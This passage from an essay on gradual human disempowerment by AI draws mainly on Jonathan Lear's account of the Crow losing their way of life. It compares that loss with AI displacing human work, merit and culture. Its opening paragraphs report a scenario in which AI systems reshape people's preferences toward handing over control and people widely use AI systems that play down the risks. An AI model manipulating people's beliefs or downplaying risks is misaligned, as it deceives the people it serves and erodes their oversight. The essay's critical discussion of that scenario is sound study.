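People might also give up control because they wanted to. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends doing so. The paper describes human beings as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand control to aligned, much more capable AI systems. On this view, people would get more of what they wanted if they left more decisions to those systems.

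People can rely on someone else's judgment without losing power. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate is still in charge of her life in every way she cares about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use AI chatbots, argues that deference isn't a problem in itself but becomes one if it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own.

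A whole society's choice is harder to judge. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture forms the preferences by which people judge culture, so AI systems that reshaped culture might change what people wanted without their feeling a loss. A large majority could then sincerely vote for the handover. Influence doesn't always make a choice unfree, since every generation gets most of its preferences from outside influences. But it is reasonable to ask whether people had honest information, and whether they would still agree if they knew how they came to hold their views.

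*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could fail that test while appearing, from outside, to consent, though its author doubts the scenario is likely. In the scenario, firms that give their AI systems more freedom do better, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. They decide that an AI that wants to make paperclips is as entitled to resources as anybody else. They say they don't care what happens in twenty years, and most of them use AI systems that play down the risks.

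Even an honest choice would have a limited effect on present projects. The young mathematician would lose the future he hoped to contribute to whether or not people voted for it. The choice might matter more to the campaigner who has spent her life getting people to take part in politics. If citizens argued for years and then voted to hand over most decisions, they would be doing what she had always wanted them to do, though for the last time. Shiffrin's point about values applies here, since the end of something valuable is easier to accept if it happened for good reasons.

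The voters' grandchildren would not have chosen the handover. If it were irreversible, one generation would have decided for all later ones. Thomas Paine, arguing against Burke in *Rights of Man* (1791), denied that any generation had the right to do that. The case would be different if later generations could cancel the handover, and voted on it every thirty years with a real chance of saying no. A town that hires a professional manager still governs itself as long as it can dismiss her. The campaigner's successors would have an enormous question to argue about at every vote, and some would presumably spend the years between votes trying to change people's minds.

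## What happened to meaning when the Crow way of life ended

The Crow were forced to give up their way of life. For most of the nineteenth century they lived on the northern plains of North America, where they followed the buffalo and fought other tribes, especially the Sioux, to protect their hunting grounds. Then hunters killed off nearly all the buffalo, and in 1884 the United States government confined the Crow to a reservation, where it outlawed war between tribes. The Crow survived and took up farming, but they could no longer do the things they had organized their lives around.

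In the late 1920s the old Crow chief Plenty Coups told his life story to Frank Linderman, a writer from Montana. He talked freely about war and stealing horses but would not talk about life after the buffalo disappeared. He said that his people's hearts fell to the ground then, and that "after this nothing happened."

Taken literally, the remark is false. Plenty Coups married, moved to the reservation and testified before Congress several times. In *Radical Hope*, the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear (2006) asks what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was trying to say something true.

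### Acts that nobody could perform any more

Lear sets aside the possibility that Plenty Coups was simply depressed. The philosopher Charles Taylor (2007), reviewing Lear's book in *A Different Kind of Courage*, explains that Lear does so because this reading ignores the chief's particular circumstances and what he may have been trying to tell people.

Lear starts with coups, the heroic exploits that won Crow warriors honour. A warrior could count a coup by planting a coup-stick in the ground in front of the enemy, marking a line he would hold or die defending. He could also count one by striking an enemy with the stick, taking a living enemy's weapon or stealing a horse tied up in the enemy's camp. Lear thinks the Crow prized such acts because a nomadic people's borders move with it, so they had to keep making their rivals recognize those borders.

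A warrior who planted his stick and died without holding the line had tried and failed. On the reservation, the Crow could not even try, because they had no enemy to face or border to defend. A young man could still push a stick into the ground, but this would no longer challenge anyone. If he took a horse from a neighbouring tribe, the police treated it as theft.

Lear illustrates this with the example of ordering a buffalo burger. If the last buffalo has died, a customer can't get one, but everyone in the restaurant understands her order. If restaurants no longer exist, nothing she says can count as ordering.

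Losing war mattered more because the rest of Crow life was tied to it. Taylor repeats a description by the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow about a century before the review. Both girls and boys got their names from a famous man's exploit, women took honour from their husbands' deeds, and people prayed above all for success in war. Without war, it was no longer clear what a chief was for or what a father should teach his son. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman who raised children on the reservation, said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

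On Lear's reading, events continued, but none of them counted as something happening by the standards the Crow had used. In his phrase, "history came to an end" for the Crow (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2006). Plenty Coups still had a collective afterlife in Scheffler's sense, since he could expect Crow people and many others to live on after him. But a young man on the reservation could share the old warriors' values completely and still have no way to act on them.

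### How much one remark can prove

Lear's reading rests on a few words that reached him indirectly. Plenty Coups spoke through a translator, as Toole notes in a chapter on Christianity and Native America. Shuvera, in *The Chickadee Dream*, quotes more of the passage, in which Plenty Coups gives Linderman a simpler reason for stopping his story, that "you know that part of my life as well as I do." Plenty Coups then says that Linderman saw what happened to the Crow, so he was willing to say that something had happened. He also says that there was little singing anywhere, which sounds more like grief than a point about concepts.

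In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, an interview, Lear says that he doesn't know what Plenty Coups meant, and that his reading was an exercise in imagination that tried to respect the known facts. A commenter on Leiter Reports (2025), who taught the book to history students at Northwestern, recalls discussing with them whether it was history, anthropology or philosophy. It works best as philosophy. Lear describes a kind of loss that people can suffer, and the example of the Crow makes his description believable, but he doesn't establish how many of them felt it. Pretty Shield's remark gives him some further support, although Linderman recorded both her words and Plenty Coups's.

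### Whether the old life stopped making sense

In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (2009), written with Sean Kelly, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objects that Lear wavers between two kinds of loss. A way of life can become impossible, or it can become unintelligible even to the people who once lived it. Similarly, someone who loses the person he loves can't have her back but knows exactly why he wants her, whereas someone who has fallen out of love can't understand what he ever saw in her and would be embarrassed if she returned.

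Dreyfus points out that both of Lear's restaurant examples are about impossibility, since people could still miss restaurants or buffalo burgers. For ordering a buffalo burger to become unintelligible, a devotee would have to become a crusading vegetarian who couldn't conceive of anyone wanting one. Dreyfus asks which of these changes Plenty Coups had undergone when he laid his coup-stick in the tomb of the Unknown Soldier. He might still have admired the warrior's life, or he might no longer have understood why anyone would fight over territory and scalp people. His readiness to tell Linderman war stories suggests that he still admired that life.

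In *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009), Lear answers that the threat is to practical intelligibility, which people overlook because they think of understanding as theoretical. Plenty Coups could evidently explain counting coups to a stranger. But a young Crow who wondered what to do with his life couldn't decide to become a great warrior, and the explanation didn't change that.

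This seems a good answer about the Crow, but Dreyfus's distinction is still useful for thinking about the future. Suppose AI systems have done all serious mathematics for two hundred years. People might envy the mathematicians of our time, who were still needed to solve problems. Or they might find it incomprehensible that anyone spent forty years on a proof, as we might if a man spent forty years copying out a telephone directory. A mathematician today could take some comfort in the first possibility, because people who envied her would at least understand what she had been trying to do.

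### Hoping without knowing what for

When he was nine, Plenty Coups went alone into the woods to seek a dream, as Crow custom required. He dreamt that a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except one, which had a chickadee in it. The Crow knew this small bird as a good listener that learned from others. According to Shuvera, the elder Yellow-Bear took the dream to mean that white people would take control and the buffalo would disappear. Other tribes had fought the white people and lost, but the Crow might keep their land if they listened as the chickadee does.

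Lear calls the attitude that Plenty Coups drew from this dream "radical hope," meaning hope for a good that the person hoping doesn't yet have the concepts to understand. A cancer researcher who hopes for a cure knows roughly what a cure would be. Plenty Coups hoped that the Crow would live well again, but he couldn't say what living well would consist of once it no longer involved hunting and war.

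It also needed a different kind of courage. Lear borrows Aristotle's idea that courage lies between cowardice and rashness, and argues that a person can show it off the battlefield by facing an uncertain future clearly. Plenty Coups allied the Crow with the United States against rival tribes, and said they did so to save their country, not because they loved the white man. He urged young people to go to university. In the early twentieth century he led delegations to Washington that kept large territories under Crow control.

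Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief who led his people to victory over General Custer in 1876, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to say whether he or Plenty Coups was right. Taylor thinks Lear's book shows that Plenty Coups was more realistic, although he accepts that the case against collaborating with a government that kept breaking its agreements can look very strong. The land that the Crow kept counts in Plenty Coups's favour, but someone who sided with Sitting Bull could accept that cooperation saved it and still think that some ways of keeping land were worse than losing it.

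Taylor is also less certain than Lear that people can sustain such an indefinite hope without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience. The Crow believed that God protected them. People who face a future under AI systems may have no comparable belief, and some who do will put their faith in the AI systems themselves.

### Whether Crow life ended

Lear speaks of cultural devastation, and Taylor writes that the Crow people's "culture is gone". In *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, the philosopher Nancy Sherman (2009) asks what it means for a culture to be annihilated. She wonders what it would mean for a nation to continue, or to stop, if the usual signs of its continuing have disappeared.

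Lear's later dealings with the Crow make it hard to accept that their culture was gone. In his interview with the University of Notre Dame, he describes a talk at Little Bighorn College on the Crow reservation soon after the book came out. Half a minute in, an elder interrupted to ask, "Who are your people?" Lear said he was Jewish and that his ancestors had been escaping Europe at about the time the Crow moved onto the reservation. The audience, who evidently thought they still had a culture to lose, then asked how the Jews had survived, because they weren't sure the Crow would still be there in fifty years.

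Some years later the Crow curator Nina Sanders put together *Apsáalooke Women and Warriors* at the Field Museum in Chicago. (Apsáalooke is another name for the Crow.) The exhibition included work by living Crow artists, and seventy Crow people came to celebrate it with a parade. At a ceremony afterwards a tribal leader told Sanders, "You have counted coups today." Lear agreed, and he says that Plenty Coups could never have imagined the phrase coming to mean this, but would have understood it if he had lived to see it.

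The Crow have a better claim than philosophers to say what counts as a coup. This weakens the objection that the leader was speaking figuratively, as people do when they call a tough lawyer a fighter, and that the original practice is still dead. Shuvera goes further and argues that the chickadee dream had already helped the Crow become the main narrators of their own lives again. The evidence is limited, since the story about Sanders comes from Lear, who had good reason to like it. Still, it suggests that the Crow way of life that depended on buffalo and war ended, and that the Crow went on to make another.

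The revival came too late to comfort Plenty Coups's generation, but if Kaczmarek and Beard are right that the worth of a sacrifice can change later, it may have added to what that generation achieved. Plenty Coups persuaded his people to put up with a life they didn't understand so that their descendants might live a good one, and the parade was part of the result. If outsiders had absorbed the Crow completely, the same sacrifice would have achieved much less, even if just as many descendants had been alive.

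### AI as a similar loss

The Point's *On Preservation*, an editors' letter from summer 2026, compares what happened to the Crow with what AI might do. The editors argue that critics of AI have focused on lost jobs and energy use and neglected the danger to the concepts people use to judge one another. Their main example is merit, which they compare to counting coups because both determine what people honour. If machines are available to do every task, and people care only whether the result "works", young people may stop seeing why it matters who did it. Doing one's own work would then be a hobbyist's preference, like using a typewriter. The editors wonder what would remain of romantic love if nobody could explain why the person who signs a love letter should also write it.

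This may underestimate how robust such concepts are. People have long been able to buy essays and hire ghostwriters, and they still know what is wrong with passing the work off as their own. Chess players still understand why consulting a phone during a game is cheating. But merit may become very hard to recognize even if people still understand what it is. Chess has officials who keep machines out of the hall, but no one does this for a student writing at home.

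Skills can lose their point even if nobody loses the concepts. A programmer writing in the London Review of Books says that very little now makes him forget himself the way writing certain programs did. Programming always seemed to him to belong to the future, and he finds it strange to think of it becoming something of the past. He can still write programs for pleasure, though, while no Crow could count coups for pleasure in the old sense.

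Some activities would become impossible in the way Lear describes. In an economy without wages, nothing anyone did would count as earning a living. If AI systems had already settled every question a mathematician could think of, she couldn't be the first to discover anything, or even try and fail. She could go through the motions, but Lear says that a Crow who went through the motions of counting coups on the reservation would be giving "a somewhat pathetic expression of nostalgia". Some of the people in Suits's utopia were troubled by something similar about building houses that nobody needed them to build.

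Taylor explains why modern people find such a loss hard to imagine. If professional football disappeared tomorrow, a champion player would suffer a hard blow, but she could still be a wife, earn money or join a political movement. A Crow warrior had no other career to turn to. Taylor's point is less reassuring if AI systems take over most skilled work at once, because the footballer would lose her next career too. But modern family life doesn't depend on work as Crow family life depended on war. A plumber can usually feel that he has brought his daughter up properly even if she never learns plumbing.

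Shanahan, Das and Thurman (2025), in *The Xeno Sutra*, also think AI could cause the devastation Lear describes, by disrupting art, religion and social relations. But they suggest it might help people recover too. Shanahan had ChatGPT write an imaginary Buddhist scripture and chose one of four versions. In their commentary, he and his colleagues find several layers of meaning in its twelve verses. They connect this with Lear's suggestion that the Crow would need a new poet, who could project the Crow past into new ways of living. They add that Buddhists find it liberating that everything is impermanent, and ask why culture should be an exception.

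Shanahan (who discloses that he works part-time for Google) and his colleagues show that careful readers can find meaning in such a text, but giving a people a way to live is much harder. Lear imagined a *Crow* poet, and Taylor argues that outside help works only if it supports a project the group has taken up for itself. An AI system might assist such a poet, but a community that asked it for a new way of life would skip the work the Crow had to do for themselves.

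### Where the comparison breaks down

A government used force against the Crow, who lost their land and freedom as well as their way of life. Their despair is therefore a poor measure of what happens to people when only their activities lose their point. Sidelined survival needn't involve any violence. Taylor mentions milder cases that are closer to it, such as mining villages in Wales and West Virginia, where the work disappeared without a conquest. But the miners also lost their wages, so even these villages don't show how people would react if they lost only the work.

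People today also have a better chance to prepare. Plenty Coups had more than twenty-five years between his dream and the reservation, but the warning couldn't save the buffalo hunt. People now are building the AI systems that may displace them, so they can still decide where to use those systems. The Point therefore argues that readers shouldn't settle for radical hope but should protect existing practices, for example on campuses that restrict AI and in reading groups that meet in the Catskills without technology. This could work well for reading and conversation, but it would do less for research mathematics.

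A more important difference is that the Crow lived on inside another human society. Plenty Coups told young people that if they learned what the white man knew, he could never oppress them again. His advice was good because Crow students could learn what white people knew, and members of Congress could follow the arguments of the Crow's lawyers. If AI systems knew things that no human being could master, people might listen as patiently as the chickadee and still not regain any influence. The Point's editors add that people have defended the destruction of the Crow way of life as a sacrifice for human progress, which the editors call disputable, while some AI enthusiasts are willing to sacrifice humanity itself.

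People sidelined by AI might be better off than the Crow in one respect. If AI systems took over from everybody, there would be no other human society to despise them or punish their children for speaking the wrong language.

The history of the Crow is good evidence that a people's survival doesn't by itself preserve its projects, and that people can make new ones without controlling the civilization around them. The tribal leader could declare that Sanders had counted coups without any power over the United States, as long as other Crow people understood the honour and agreed that she deserved it. Even that shared understanding could be at risk in the most extreme future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which culture operates mainly between AI systems and people understand the world largely through them. A community might then depend on AI systems to understand its own traditions.

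Sanders's task was also difficult. Lear watched her struggle for a year over how to design the exhibition and who would decide what went into it. If an AI system could have produced a better exhibition in an afternoon, the leader might not have compared her to a warrior.
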